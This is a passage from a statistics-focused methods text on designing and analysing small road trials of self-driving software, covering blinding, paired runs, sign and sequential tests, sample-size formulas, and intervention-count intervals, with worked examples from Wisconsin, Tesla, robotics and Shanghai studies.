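Balancing the order of runs, or choosing it by coin toss, removes carry-over only when both systems affect the next run equally. Suppose the new system drives so slowly that the queue behind it delays the next run by 20 seconds, while the baseline leaves no queue. The new system goes first in three of the six pairs, so it delays the baseline in those three. The baseline's average time rises by 10 seconds, which makes the new system look 10 seconds better than it is.

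A longer pause between the two runs lets the queue clear, but it also lets the crowd change, which pairing was meant to prevent. A team can check for carry-over from the first run to the second by comparing the pairs in which the new system went first with those in which it went second. If the difference between the systems varies greatly with the order, the first run of each pair is safer to trust, but using only first runs discards half the data.

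Sometimes the order of the conditions cannot be random. In a simulator, *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) compared a speed-control function with a version that learned from the driver's corrections. The learning version needed the corrections from the first drives, so people always used it second, when they had more practice. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and point out that customers would use the two versions in the same order.

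### What the safety driver knows

A safety driver who expects the new system to fail will hover over the brake and press it sooner, so the new system has more interventions. Neither pairing nor random order helps, because the driver has the same expectation in every pair. The usual remedy is blinding, which means hiding from the driver and the operator which system is running. Someone else loads the software under a neutral label.

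Blinding works better when the team writes down in advance what counts as a failure. Three researchers working with Kress-Gazit watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and put the cup down so that it tipped over. Two called it a failure and one a success. They advise having the person who designed the behaviour write the criteria and somebody else apply them. In a road trial, the equivalent is a written rule for when the safety driver should brake, such as a minimum distance from the kerb.

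It also matters who knows which system is running. In *TriDrive* (2026), 14 people drove with two systems that monitor the driver's attention. The researchers alternated the order and hid from participants which system was which. They don't report hiding it from the experimenter, who sat in the passenger seat throughout and may have known, so a remark or a glance could have revealed it. An alternating order is also predictable, because anyone who learns the order for one participant knows it for the next.

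Nobody can blind a safety driver to how a car moves. If one version brakes late and the other early, the driver will notice within a few runs, however the versions are labeled.

### Measuring the traffic and adjusting for it

A team that cannot match the traffic can still record it, and this helps even in a paired trial. For example, a team driving twelve unpaired runs could note whether the route was quiet or busy at the start of each.

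| Route at the start | New system | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 5 runs, average 150 s | 2 runs, average 155 s |
| Busy | 1 run, 240 s | 4 runs, average 230 s |
| Average of all six runs | 165 s | 205 s |
| Average if half the runs were busy | 195 s | 192.5 s |

The new system looks 40 seconds faster because it mostly drove when the route was quiet. When quiet and busy conditions are weighted equally, it is 2.5 seconds slower. However, this correction is uncertain because the new system's figure for busy conditions comes from a single run.

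With counts instead of two categories, the team can estimate how many seconds each additional pedestrian adds to a run and subtract the crowd's effect from the gap between the systems. If the new system is 20 seconds faster but had 12 fewer pedestrians on the route at the start of its runs, and each pedestrian adds about 1.5 seconds, the difference in crowds accounts for 18 of the 20 seconds. Statisticians call such a measured condition a covariate. Twelve runs are enough to roughly estimate the effect of one covariate, perhaps two, but not many.

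The covariates should be things the tested car cannot influence, such as the number of pedestrians on a fixed camera at the moment of departure, the phase of the first traffic light, and the number of vehicles ahead. The number of pedestrians the car meets along the way is unsuitable because a slow car spends longer on the route and meets more of them. Adjusting for those encounters would hide some of the effect of the car's own slowness. The same problem applies to red lights later in the run.

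*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) describes a more elaborate version for large amounts of road data. The researchers summarise each recorded traffic scene as a set of numbers and test whether a computer can distinguish the scenes from two road tests. If it can barely do so, the mixes are similar and need no correction. If the difference is moderate, they locate it and calibrate the result. If it is large, they stop, because the two tests have too little in common. They assume the same driving system in both tests, since with two different systems the cars would cause part of the difference between the scenes.

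Adjustment can only account for conditions that somebody measured. A pedestrian count, for example, doesn't show whether people are dawdling because it is the first warm day of spring. Both runs of a pair take place on the same day, so they share that condition.

### The Wisconsin field experiment

In November 2026, a team led from the University of Wisconsin–Madison used most of these precautions with a single electric van. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether an improvement measured in a simulator would appear on a real road. They compared two versions of a published driving model, ReCogDrive. One had learned by imitating human drivers, and the other had been trained further by reinforcement learning, with a simulator's driving score as the reward. Across 12,118 scenes, the further-trained version scored 0.904 on that measure and the imitation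 version scored 0.861, partly because the further-trained version left the drivable area less often. Training a model to raise a score usually does raise it, so the researchers needed evidence from outside the simulator.

Both versions used the same front camera and the same software for following a planned path, and both replanned every 0.8 seconds. The van could not exceed 4 metres per second, about 14 kilometres an hour. The main route was 144 metres long. It ran straight for about 25 metres, curved left by about 55 degrees, and then ran straight for another 50 metres. Every drive began within 3 metres of the same point, in daylight and on a dry road.

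The team drove the two versions in pairs, grouped into blocks of two. Each block had one pair in each order, and the team chose at random which pair came first. The safety driver and the operator saw only blind labels. A drive ended when the safety driver braked, steered or accelerated, or when the van stalled, ran out of time or reached the end of the route. The score was the share of the route completed, taken from the van's control records.

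However, Huang and colleagues hardly faced the traffic problem. They describe no pedestrians or other vehicles on the route and list the absence of obstacles among the experiment's limitations. The experiment shows how to match start, order, weather and the driver's knowledge, but provides no evidence of how either version behaves around people.

| Pair | Went first | Imitation version stopped at | Tuned version stopped at | Gap, as a share of the route |
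|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imitation | 43 m | 55 m | 8.2% |
| 2 | Tuned | 30 m | 57 m | 18.6% |
| 3 | Tuned | 39 m | 49 m | 6.9% |
| 4 | Imitation | 45 m | 47 m | 0.8% |
| 5 | Tuned | 45 m | 48 m | 1.8% |
| 6 | Imitation | 44 m | 54 m | 6.9% |

Neither version finished the route in any of the 12 drives. Both planned paths that cut towards the inner kerb, and the safety driver intervened in the first half of the curve every time. The tuned version got further in all six pairs, averaging 51.6 metres against the imitation version's 41.2, and its worst drive went further than the imitation version's best. The extra 10.4 metres amount to about 2.6 seconds of driving at the speed limit, so the tuned version went wrong later but still could not drive the curve.

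The order of the runs does not seem to explain the gap, which averaged about 13 metres when the tuned version went first and 8 metres when it went second. Pair 2 raises the average a lot because the imitation version lasted only 30 metres, but without that pair the average gap is still 7 metres.

The team also drove a 60-metre straight route and a route with a right curve. Both versions completed the straight route in all three pairs, so it was too easy to show a difference between them. The team drove only one pair on the right curve, in which the imitation version reached 83 metres and the tuned version reached 98.

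### Six wins out of six

Huang and colleagues used a sign test, which counts only which version won each pair. If the two versions were equally good, each would have a probability of 1/2 of winning a given pair. The probability that the tuned version wins all six is then

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = (1/2)⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

This value is one-sided because it covers only the outcome the simulator had predicted. A two-sided test, which also counts six wins for the imitation version, would give 2/64, or 0.031. If the tuned version had won only five of the six pairs, the one-sided value would have been 7/64, or 0.11, which most researchers would not find convincing.

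The calculation ignores the size of each win, so the narrow win in pair 4 counts as much as the 27-metre win in pair 2. It also assumes that six pairs were planned from the start, which Huang and colleagues do not state, and that the pairs are independent. The random order does not guarantee independence, because three blocks with two possible orders each allow only eight schedules. If the versions were identical and each distance depended only on when the drive took place, the tuned version would still have won all six pairs under one schedule in eight. The value of 0.016 therefore depends on both the coin tosses and the reasonable assumption that chance events in one pair did not affect the next.

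### Why the sequential test was still undecided

The researchers' other test, a sequential test, was inconclusive on the same six pairs. A sequential test lets a team check the results after every pair and stop when they are clear, which suits expensive road trials. An ordinary test used this way no longer guarantees its stated error rate, because each check is another opportunity for a chance result to look like a real gain. Huang and colleagues showed this by using simulated driving data to construct thousands of comparisons with no real gain. An ordinary test with a nominal error rate of 2.5 per cent, repeated after every ten recordings, wrongly found a gain in 5.9 per cent of them, while the sequential test found none.

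One can think of their test as a series of bets. For every possible value of the true average gain, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, so the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The researchers rule out a value when the capital reaches 20, and the remaining values form the interval.

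To show that the tuned version is better, they have to rule out zero. The gambler puts half the capital on a gain and half on a loss. Each pair produces a difference d, the tuned version's share of the route minus the imitation version's, which lies between −1 and +1. In this experiment, each pair multiplied the half bet on a gain by 1 + 0.75d. Even if the tuned version had finished the route every time while the imitation version never moved, d would have been 1 in every pair, and the capital after six pairs would have been

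½ × 1.75⁶ ≈ 14.4

That is below 20, so no result from six pairs could have ruled out a difference of zero. The researchers' rules also required at least ten pairs before any decision. With the differences they measured, the capital rose only from 1 to about 1.04. At an average gain of 0.072 of the route per pair, reaching 20 would take about 70 pairs.

After six pairs, the interval ran from −0.50 to +0.57, so the true average gain could be anything from a loss of 72 metres to an improvement of 82 metres. The interval is so wide because the method assumes almost nothing about the differences except that they lie between −1 and +1. The method allows for the possibility that, in the seventh pair, the imitation version completes the whole route while the tuned version stalls at the start. Someone who has watched the van stop in the same part of the same curve twelve times would consider this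 very unlikely, but the test doesn't use that information.

The sign test shows that the tuned version would rarely win all six pairs if the two versions were equally good. The sequential test gives a range of possible values for the average gain that stays valid even if the team stops whenever it likes, and after six pairs that range still includes nearly all the plausible values. A reader who wants to know whether the direction of the simulator's result held up on this van and this curve can rely mainly on the sign test. Someone deciding whether to replace the older version has more reason to wait for the sequential test, or to fix a larger number of pairs in advance. In the researchers' simulated data, a single test on a sample of fixed size detected nearly as many real gains as the sequential test and used less than half the data.

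### The driver's guesses

After every drive, the safety driver guessed which version had been running. On the main route, 2 of the 12 guesses were right. Random guessing would give about six right answers, and two or fewer in only about 2 per cent of cases. The blinding may therefore have failed, with the driver noticing a difference but attributing it to the wrong version, perhaps by assuming that the version that got further was the imitation version. On the other two routes, all six definite guesses were right, and the driver answered "don't know" twice.

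This matters because the score depended on when the safety driver braked. If the driver was more patient with the version they believed was improved, the imitation version received most of that patience on the main route, and the real gap may be larger than 10.4 metres. If the driver instead came to trust whichever label had got further the last time, that trust would have favoured the tuned version and widened the measured gap. Using a new label for every drive would have made either expectation harder to form, as would asking the driver to guess before the curve, when they had not yet seen how the drive ended.

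An automatic judge would avoid the problem, but Huang and colleagues found none that worked. They showed clips from the van's front camera to three AI models that interpret images, and asked how likely each drive was to need an intervention. Each clip ended before any intervention. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.17, 0.07 and 0.11. They rated the straight drives, which the van always completed, as riskier than most of the drives on the curves.

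## What a few runs and a few vehicles can establish

The Wisconsin team needed only six pairs of drives to show which of two software versions got further round one curve, because the same version got further in every pair. In most trials the two systems' results overlap, and the number of runs a team needs depends on how much runs vary and how small a difference it hopes to detect. A team also has to decide what to repeat, since a hundred runs in one car provide little evidence about other cars.

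### Runs needed to detect a difference

Suppose a team wants to compare the average travel times of two systems and drives each one n times, without pairing the runs. The usual formula for n is

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of single runs and δ is the smallest true difference that the team wants to be able to detect. The other two numbers set the risk of error. With z₁ = 1.96, the team has a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference between systems that are equally fast. With z₂ = 0.84, it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that really is as large as δ. Most researchers use these values, which make (z₁ + z₂)² about 7.85.

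In the Tokyo car-sharing trial, the two average times differed by about 53 seconds, but the researchers published no standard deviation. Assume, purely for illustration, that it was 30 seconds under both methods. The formula then gives

2 × 7.85 × 30² / 53² ≈ 5.03

or 6 runs per method after rounding up. If the true difference were only 10 seconds, the team would need

2 × 7.85 × 30² / 10² ≈ 141

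runs per method. A difference about a fifth as large takes 28 times as many runs, because the formula squares δ.

The assumed 30 seconds is realistic for a trip of about 200 seconds. *Test Vehicle Techniques*, a chapter of a 1998 US Federal Highway Administration handbook, lists the typical variation in trip times for ordinary test cars. On main city streets, the standard deviation is about 9 per cent of the average time where there are fewer than three traffic signals per mile, and 15 per cent where there are more than six, which is 30 seconds on a 200-second trip. A campus has fewer signals and more people crossing, so a team there should measure the variation in a pilot.

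According to FHWA, road agencies typically drive three to six runs per route, which puts the accuracy at or below the lowest level in its tables. Louisiana's road agency, DOTD, requires at least five in each direction in each peak hour, and more if there is congestion. These run counts are for estimating one average, which takes fewer runs than comparing two. On a street where travel times vary by 15 per cent, FHWA's tables require 12 runs to know the average to within 10 per cent. Detecting a 10 per cent difference between two systems on that street would take 36 runs of each, because both averages are uncertain and the team also wants a good chance of noticing the difference.

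A pilot run in a quiet week can easily miss the rare long delays, and the team would then plan far too small a trial. In the invented example from the Tokyo trial, three runs took 157 to 160 seconds and the fourth, delayed by a lorry, took 320, giving a standard deviation of 81 seconds. If both systems met such delays at that rate, detecting a difference of 53 seconds would take 37 runs per system instead of 6.

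Pairing reduces the number of runs. With ρ again the correlation between the two runs of a pair, the number of pairs is

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² × (1 − ρ) / δ²

With a correlation of 0.7, again an illustrative figure, detecting a 10-second difference takes about 43 pairs, or 86 runs instead of 282. At four runs a day, as in the campus schedule described earlier, that is 22 days instead of 71. With a correlation of only 0.4, the team would need 85 pairs.

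A team with a fixed budget can instead solve the formula for the smallest difference it could reliably detect. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* for two robots that opened the doors and drawers of randomly arranged IKEA shelves. For drawers, the smallest detectable difference in success rate was 23 percentage points, and the measured difference was 24. For the twelve-run campus schedule, with six pairs and the illustrative figures above, the same calculation gives about 33 seconds after a correction for the small number of pairs. A team that follows this schedule and finds no significant difference has not shown that the systems are equally fast, because it would miss a true difference of 20 seconds more than half the time.

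### More runs or more vehicles

The calculations so far treat every run as a replicate, which is right for a claim about one car on one route. For a claim about a vehicle model, the cars are the replicates. They differ in the alignment of their sensors, the wear on their brakes and often their software. If V cars make R runs each, the variance of the overall average is

σ_v² / V + σ_r² / (V × R)

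where σ_v is the standard deviation between cars and σ_r the standard deviation between runs of the same car. Extra runs shrink only the run term, while extra cars shrink both.

Suppose, again for illustration, that σ_v is 10 seconds, σ_r is 30 seconds, and the team can make 100 runs. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the half-width of the 95 per cent interval is the standard error times a multiplier that depends on the number of cars.

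| Cars | Runs per car | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% interval for the model's average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 7.7 s | 12.7 | ±98 s |
| 5 | 20 | 5.4 s | 2.8 | ±15 s |
| 10 | 10 | 4.4 s | 2.3 | ±10 s |
| 20 | 5 | 3.7 s | 2.1 | ±8 s |

The standard error for two cars is less than twice that for ten, so most of the gap between ±98 and ±10 seconds comes from the multiplier. The multiplier is large for two cars because the team has to estimate how much cars differ using its own data, and two cars provide only one comparison. The team can't tell whether those two are unusually alike or unusually different. Adding a third, fourth and fifth car narrows the interval greatly, but after about ten, each additional car narrows it only a little.

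Even a thousand runs with each of the same two cars would lower the standard error only from 7.7 to 7.1 seconds. Gläßer and colleagues derive the same kind of lower limit on the standard error for their robots, where shelf arrangements take the place of cars, and note that only more arrangements can reduce it.

### When one car is enough

The between-vehicle term matters only if the claim extends to cars that were not in the trial. For a claim about the average of the two cars the team drove, only the run term matters, and 100 runs give an interval of about ±6 seconds.

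One car is enough to support several useful claims. A university group with a single prototype may only want to know which of two software versions to keep. It can test both on the same car, as the Wisconsin researchers did with their van, so that a slow brake or a crooked camera affects both. One car is also enough for a proof of concept like those in Tokyo.

The same design is weaker evidence that the new version is better on every car of that model. The new version might rely more heavily on the front camera and gain less on a car whose camera points slightly to the left. To test this claim, each car should drive with both versions, and the relevant variation is how much the gap between versions differs from car to car. That may well be smaller than the variation in travel time between cars, because a car that is always slow is slow with both versions.

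If the gap varies by only 3 seconds between cars, two cars driving 50 pairs each still give an interval of about ±40 seconds for the average gap, because the multiplier is still 12.7. Ten cars driving 10 pairs each give an interval of about ±6 seconds.

### Three Teslas and a row of cones

One study of how much cars of the same model can differ is *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* (Bauchwitz and Cummings, 2020), which tested three Model 3s from 2018, picked at random from a car-sharing service in North Carolina. The cars ran Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature rather than an automated driving system.

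On a test track, each car drove ten times at 25 miles per hour towards a simulated construction site, where a yellow line shifted the lane and seven cones blocked the old one. Two of the cars avoided the cones in all ten runs. The third steered towards them in all ten, and the driver had to swerve.

Two of the three Model 3s avoided the cones in all ten of their runs, and the third failed to avoid them in all ten. Because each car's result never changed, its last nine runs added no evidence about the model. The evidence is therefore two cars that passed and one that failed, which is compatible with anything from about a tenth of such cars passing to nearly all of them. Treating the 30 runs as independent would give the misleadingly precise estimate that the Model 3 avoids the cones in two thirds of cases, give or take 17 percentage points.

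Extra runs of the same car were informative in other tests from the same study. When the driver nudged the steering wheel so that the car drifted out of its lane, the three cars gave no warning and no steering help in half of all runs, and the researchers found no significant difference between them. On a sharply curved stretch without lane markings, the car that had failed with the cones gave its first warning within about 50 metres in five runs and after more than 370 metres in the other five. A team usually cannot know in advance whether results will vary more between cars or between runs, so it makes sense to start with a pilot of a few runs in each of several cars.

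The study cannot show why the third car was different. It had a newer computer chip, all-wheel drive and a later software version, received the evening before testing began. Each car also did all its track runs on a single day, so the differences between cars may partly be due to the day. The researchers found that brightness had varied between the cars' runs, and suspected that light affected the cameras in some of the tests. The two cars that avoided the cones had the same type of hardware and, on the track, the same software version, so the track tests compared two configurations of the Model 3.

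### Days, sites and safety drivers

The same reasoning applies to days as to cars. Forty runs on one Tuesday give a precise average for that Tuesday. Four runs on each of ten weekdays take the same amount of driving and also show how much the result changes with the weather, the timetable and the roadworks. With only one day, the team cannot estimate how much days differ, so it cannot calculate an interval for weekdays in general. With two days it can, but the multiplier is again 12.7. For ordinary timed trips, FHWA likewise tells agencies to spread their runs evenly over the period of interest and over several weekdays.

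Driving both systems every day does not cancel out a condition's effect on only one of them. If the new system drives poorly on wet leaves, its advantage may disappear for a week in November, and researchers will see this only if the trial includes such days.

Sites are the hardest thing to repeat, because each new campus or town usually means a new map, a new permit and different local habits, and most trials have only one. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, advises that when sites differ a lot, testing at more of them may be worth more than extra repetition in training. A team that can test at only one site can still name it and limit its claim to that place.

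Safety drivers are replicates too, though this is easy to overlook. FHWA warns that in ordinary timed trips, differences between test drivers probably matter more than whether they try to match the average speed of the traffic or to pass as many vehicles as pass them. In a trial that counts interventions, a cautious safety driver raises the count in every run, so a team with one safety driver has only one replicate for any claim about how often people would take over.

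These sources of variation add up, so extra runs help only until the run term is small compared with the others.

### False replication

False replication means counting correlated runs, or parts of runs, as if they were independent. The 30 Tesla runs are one example. With the illustrative figures above, 100 runs by two cars give about as much information about the model as one run by each of 17 cars. A team that treats them as 100 independent runs would report an interval of ±6 seconds for the model when the correct interval is ±98 seconds.

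The mistake is easiest to make with data that sensors record many times a second. A car that logs its distance to the nearest pedestrian ten times a second collects 1,500 measurements in a 150-second run, but they all come from the same crowd and the same drive. Gao and colleagues, working with robots, count an attempt of 1,000 steps as a single trial. Runs in quick succession can also be correlated, for example if they all pass the same badly parked van.

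Gläßer and colleagues' drawer test shows how much it can matter whether attempts or test arrangements are treated as replicates. Their four-legged robot made 88 attempts to open drawers on six shelf arrangements, and their wheeled robot made 288 on eight. If the 376 attempts were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference in success rates would be about 18 points wide. The researchers treated the arrangements as replicates and got an interval from 4 to 45 points, more than twice as wide. The arrangements differed in difficulty. Overall, the four-legged robot succeeded in 88 per cent of its attempts and the wheeled robot in 64 per cent. But the four-legged robot succeeded in only 65 per cent on one small subset of arrangements, while the wheeled robot succeeded in 71 per cent on another. A laboratory that had tested each robot only on those subsets would have ranked them in the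 wrong order.

The simplest remedy is to calculate one number per replicate and analyse only those numbers. For a claim about the vehicle model, a team with ten cars would average each car's runs and analyse the ten averages. This also keeps a car with more runs from dominating the result. Another remedy is to resample whole groups. The team draws ten cars at random from its ten, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result using all the runs of the drawn cars. It repeats this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. Gao and colleagues recommend resampling by task, run or site for robots. Resampling cars works badly with only two or three, because so few different draws are possible.

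### What robotics has worked out for small trials

Robotics laboratories also have to draw conclusions from few attempts, because somebody has to reset the scene after each one. They mostly compare policies, which are learned programs that choose a robot's actions, and mostly score each attempt as a success or a failure. In a pancake task, one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts (83 per cent) and another in 11 of 17 (65 per cent), yet Kress-Gazit and colleagues calculate an 11 per cent chance that the second policy is really better.

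Success rates need many trials because a single success or failure carries so little information. The sample-size formula still works if σ² is p × (1 − p), where p is the success rate. To tell 60 from 70 per cent, p is about 0.65, and the formula gives

2 × 7.85 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.10² ≈ 357

Gao and colleagues estimate that about 356 independent trials per policy are needed. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, uses 10 trials per task and reports that a success rate near 50 per cent is then uncertain by about 30 points either way. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a protocol of 50 trials per task and policy on real robots, and notes that the team that designed the protocol chose the number without deriving it. That team still warns of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

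Sequential tests, which the Wisconsin researchers used on the road, can make some of these trials unnecessary. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues designed one for success and failure counts in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025). A team using it first fixes the largest number of trials it could run, say 500 per policy, and spreads the permitted 5 per cent risk of a false alarm evenly over them. For every number of trials up to that maximum, the method works out which combinations of successes would be rare enough, if the two policies were equally good, to justify stopping. The team can check the results after every trial because the method already accounts for the repeated checks.

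Sequential tests save many trials when one policy is much better than the other. In a towel-folding task, an early version of a policy succeeded in 56 per cent of 50 trials and a longer-trained version in 92 per cent. Snyder and colleagues applied three sequential tests to the results in their original order, and the tests would have stopped after 17 to 23 trials per version. Raising the maximum from 50 to 500 trials delayed the decision of their own test only from the 19th trial to the 23rd. In the simulated and real comparisons they tried, their test needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

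Early stopping does not help when results are close. The researchers also measured a robot's success rate at 59 per cent in more cluttered kitchens and 68 per cent in less cluttered ones. After 100 attempts in each, none of their sequential tests had reached a decision, and they estimate that reaching one would take about 500 attempts.

A more detailed score can help more than a more sophisticated statistical test. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) gave partial credit for the steps a robot completed, so a robot that finishes nine tenths of a task scores better than one that never moves. They reanalysed comparisons of two policies on five simulated and five real tasks.

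| Way of comparing the policies | Trials on five simulated tasks | Trials on five real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 2,000 | 500 |
| Sequential, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| Sequential, partial credit | 598 | 286 |

In one of the real tasks, cutting an apple, 50 attempts per policy were not enough to distinguish the policies when each attempt was scored as a success or failure, but 29 were enough with partial credit. In another, installing a bicycle part, neither scoring method distinguished the policies.

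A road team can score the share of the route that a car completes before the first intervention, as the Wisconsin team did. If that team had counted completed curves instead, every system would have scored zero. However, partial credit rewards a system for getting further through a junction before the safety driver takes over, even though it still fails to get a passenger through.

The partial-credit test requires scores between 0 and 1, so a team has to convert travel times to that range before using them. The test works like the betting test in the Wisconsin experiment, except that the stake adapts to earlier results. In each pair, the gambler's capital grows by a factor of at most 1 + d, where d is the difference between the two scores, and the test ends when the capital reaches 20. Suppose the new system is exactly 53 seconds faster in every pair. If the team scores times on a scale from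 0 to 600 seconds, d is 53/600, or 0.088, and reaching 20 takes at least 36 pairs. On a scale from 130 to 250 seconds, d is 0.44, and 9 pairs could be enough. However, the narrower scale counts a run of 400 seconds the same as one of 250 seconds, so the comparison ignores the long delays that passengers may mind most. The team has to choose the scale before seeing any results.

A team with several software versions must also decide how to divide its runs among them. *AnyRank* (2026) describes a method that gives more trials to the versions that are hardest to tell apart. The method can use simulator results as a starting point. If those results are wrong, it takes longer, but its conclusions are no less reliable.

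All these methods assume that trials are independent. A laboratory can come close by putting the robot, the towel and the lighting back as they were. On a road, rain and crowds carry over from one run to the next. If a sequential test stops early, after 9 pairs, the team may have driven on only two or three days, and the result may hold only for those days. Setting a minimum number of days in advance prevents this.

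### Designs for common claims

The designs in this table use the illustrative figures above, which a team should replace with figures from its own pilot. The numbers of days and sites are rules of thumb, chosen because the multiplier is very large with only two or three replicates.

| Claim | Replicate needed | Smallest sensible design |
|---|---|---|
| The system can complete this route in traffic | One run | One car and one completed run, with a record of the conditions |
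| On this car and route, the new system is about 50 seconds faster | Run | 6 runs per system, in pairs with random order |
| On this car and route, the new system is about 10 seconds faster | Pair of runs | About 43 pairs |
| The new system completes 70% of runs without an intervention, and the old one 60% | Run | About 356 runs per system, or fewer with a graded score |
| The new system is faster on ordinary weekdays | Day | Two pairs a day on ten weekdays |
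| The new system is faster on this vehicle model | Vehicle | Ten cars, each driving ten pairs |
| The new system is faster on campuses in general | Site | Five campuses, with several days at each |

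## Repeated public-road laps scored by driver interventions

Many teams test a self-driving system on public roads by driving the same loop several times and counting how often the safety driver takes over. With a system under development, this usually happens at least once per lap on a 20 km loop. Because the result is a count of events, judging how much of it is chance takes slightly different arithmetic than it would for a travel time or a success rate.

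### Twelve laps in Shanghai

Horizon Robotics, a Chinese supplier of driving chips and software, tested the learned driving model *EponaX* this way. Ten times a second, the model uses images from six cameras and route guidance to produce a path for the next six seconds. The researchers chose four loops in Shanghai, each 19 to 21 km long, and drove three laps of each, 236 km in total. They drove by day and at night, in rain and in strong light, and partly on highways. They recorded what prompted each intervention.

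| Loop | Distance, three laps | All interventions | Safety-related | Safety-related per 100 km | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhangjiang Innovation Park | 58.4 km | 18 | 6 | 10.3 | 3.8 to 22.4 |
| Zhangjiang East and Sunqiao | 58.1 km | 16 | 2 | 3.4 | 0.4 to 12.4 |
| Chuansha | 58.9 km | 18 | 2 | 3.4 | 0.4 to 12.3 |
| Caotanghe | 61.0 km | 12 | 2 | 3.3 | 0.4 to 11.8 |
| All four | 236.3 km | 64 | 12 | 5.1 | 2.6 to 8.9 |

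The researchers give a safety-related intervention rate for each loop, and multiplying these rates by the distances driven gives counts of 6, 2, 2 and 2. They attribute about 80 per cent of the 64 interventions to traffic rules and navigation. Safety drivers took over at 24 of 570 traffic lights (4.2 per cent), and at other times because the car had picked the wrong lane for its route. The other 12 interventions involved wide turns and other safety problems. Counting the 24 traffic-light interventions as safety-related too gives 36 events, or 15 per 100 km, three times the published rate.

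The abstract gives an average of 3 to 5 safety-related interventions per 100 km. The 3 is roughly the rate on the three better loops, and the 5 is the rate for all four together. The Zhangjiang Innovation Park loop had a rate of 10.3, above that range.

### An interval for a count

If interventions happen independently and at a steady average rate, the probability of exactly k interventions in a test where μ are expected is

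P(k) = e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

This is the Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation is the square root of μ, so a count that averages 12 would typically vary by about 3.5 from one test to the next even if the car didn't change.

Given 12 observed events, the 95 per cent interval for μ runs from 6.2, where the probability of 12 or more events is 2.5 per cent, to 21.0, where the probability of 12 or fewer is 2.5 per cent. Dividing these limits by 2.36, the distance in hundreds of kilometres, gives 2.6 to 8.9 events per 100 km. EponaX may therefore need a safety-related takeover as often as every 11 km or as rarely as every 38 km, on average.

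The intervals for single loops are much wider and overlap almost completely. The Zhangjiang Innovation Park loop had six of the 12 events in a quarter of the distance, but this is weak evidence that it was harder than the others. If all four loops were equally hard, one of them would still have six or more of the 12 events about one time in five. If the team had driven twice as far, with six laps of each loop, and the rates had stayed the same, the worst loop would have had 12 of 24 events. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about three times in a hundred, so the team could have begun to rank the loops.

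These intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because the laps repeat the same junctions. If every lap of a loop passes the same lights, the 570 encounters are 190 lights passed three times each. Suppose the model misreads eight of those lights on every lap, so that eight faults produce 24 interventions. Treating the encounters as 570 independent trials gives an interval of about 3 to 6 per cent for the failure rate, whereas 8 failures among 190 lights give about 2 to 8 per cent. Interventions on wide turns may also be repeats. The six safety-related interventions on the worst loop could come from six unrelated moments or from the same two awkward bends on each lap.

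In *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020) propose maps that divide the test area into a grid and colour each cell by the number of driver takeovers there. They also split each trip by type of road, so that a car tested mostly on easy streets does not look better than one tested in alleys full of pedestrians.

### One lap per variant

The Horizon Robotics researchers also used road tests to choose between versions of their model, driving one lap of the Zhangjiang Innovation Park loop with each. They kept the vehicle, controller and safety-driver procedure the same. They note that "Traffic varies by lap", and they do not describe testing versions in back-to-back pairs or blinding the driver to which version was running.

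| Version | Interventions | Compared with | Interventions | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the car's current action as an input | 63 | Does not receive it | 8 | about 0.00000000001 |
| Planner reads only the last of the network's 28 layers | 76 | Planner reads all 28 layers | 9 | smaller still |
| Trained to predict future scenes only | 13 | Trained to predict the current scene too | 8 | 0.38 |
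| Trained to predict 1 second ahead | 23 | Trained to predict up to 10 seconds ahead | 9 | 0.02 |
| Trained to predict up to 10 seconds ahead | 9 | Trained to predict up to 20 seconds ahead | 5 | 0.42 |

The p-values, which the researchers do not give, come from a simple argument. If two versions are equally good and the two laps equally hard, each intervention is as likely to fall in one lap as in the other, like the toss of a coin. The third comparison has 13 + 8 = 21 interventions. Of the 2²¹ = 2,097,152 ways in which 21 coins can fall, 401,930 have eight heads or fewer, so

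401,930 / 2,097,152 ≈ 0.19

Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives 0.38, so more than a third of comparisons between two identical versions would look at least this uneven. With 21 interventions, only a split of 16 to 5 or wider would give a p-value below 0.05. For 63 against 8, the same calculation with 71 coins gives about one in a hundred billion.

The coin argument does not account for traffic. Paz and colleagues ran an automated mail van on the campus of the University of California San Diego in the summer and autumn of 2019, with one safety driver making every takeover. The van drove 414 metres between interventions in the summer and 283 metres in the autumn, when students were moving in and starting classes. The team put this 46 per cent rise in the intervention rate down to the busier campus, although new software releases may have contributed.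 A busier lap could also explain much of the gap between 13 and 8. Traffic would have had to make one lap nearly eight times as hard as the other to explain the gap between 63 and 8.

The sample-size formula for travel times also works for counts, because the variance of a Poisson count equals its average. With λ₁ and λ₂ as the average counts per lap, the number of laps per version is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

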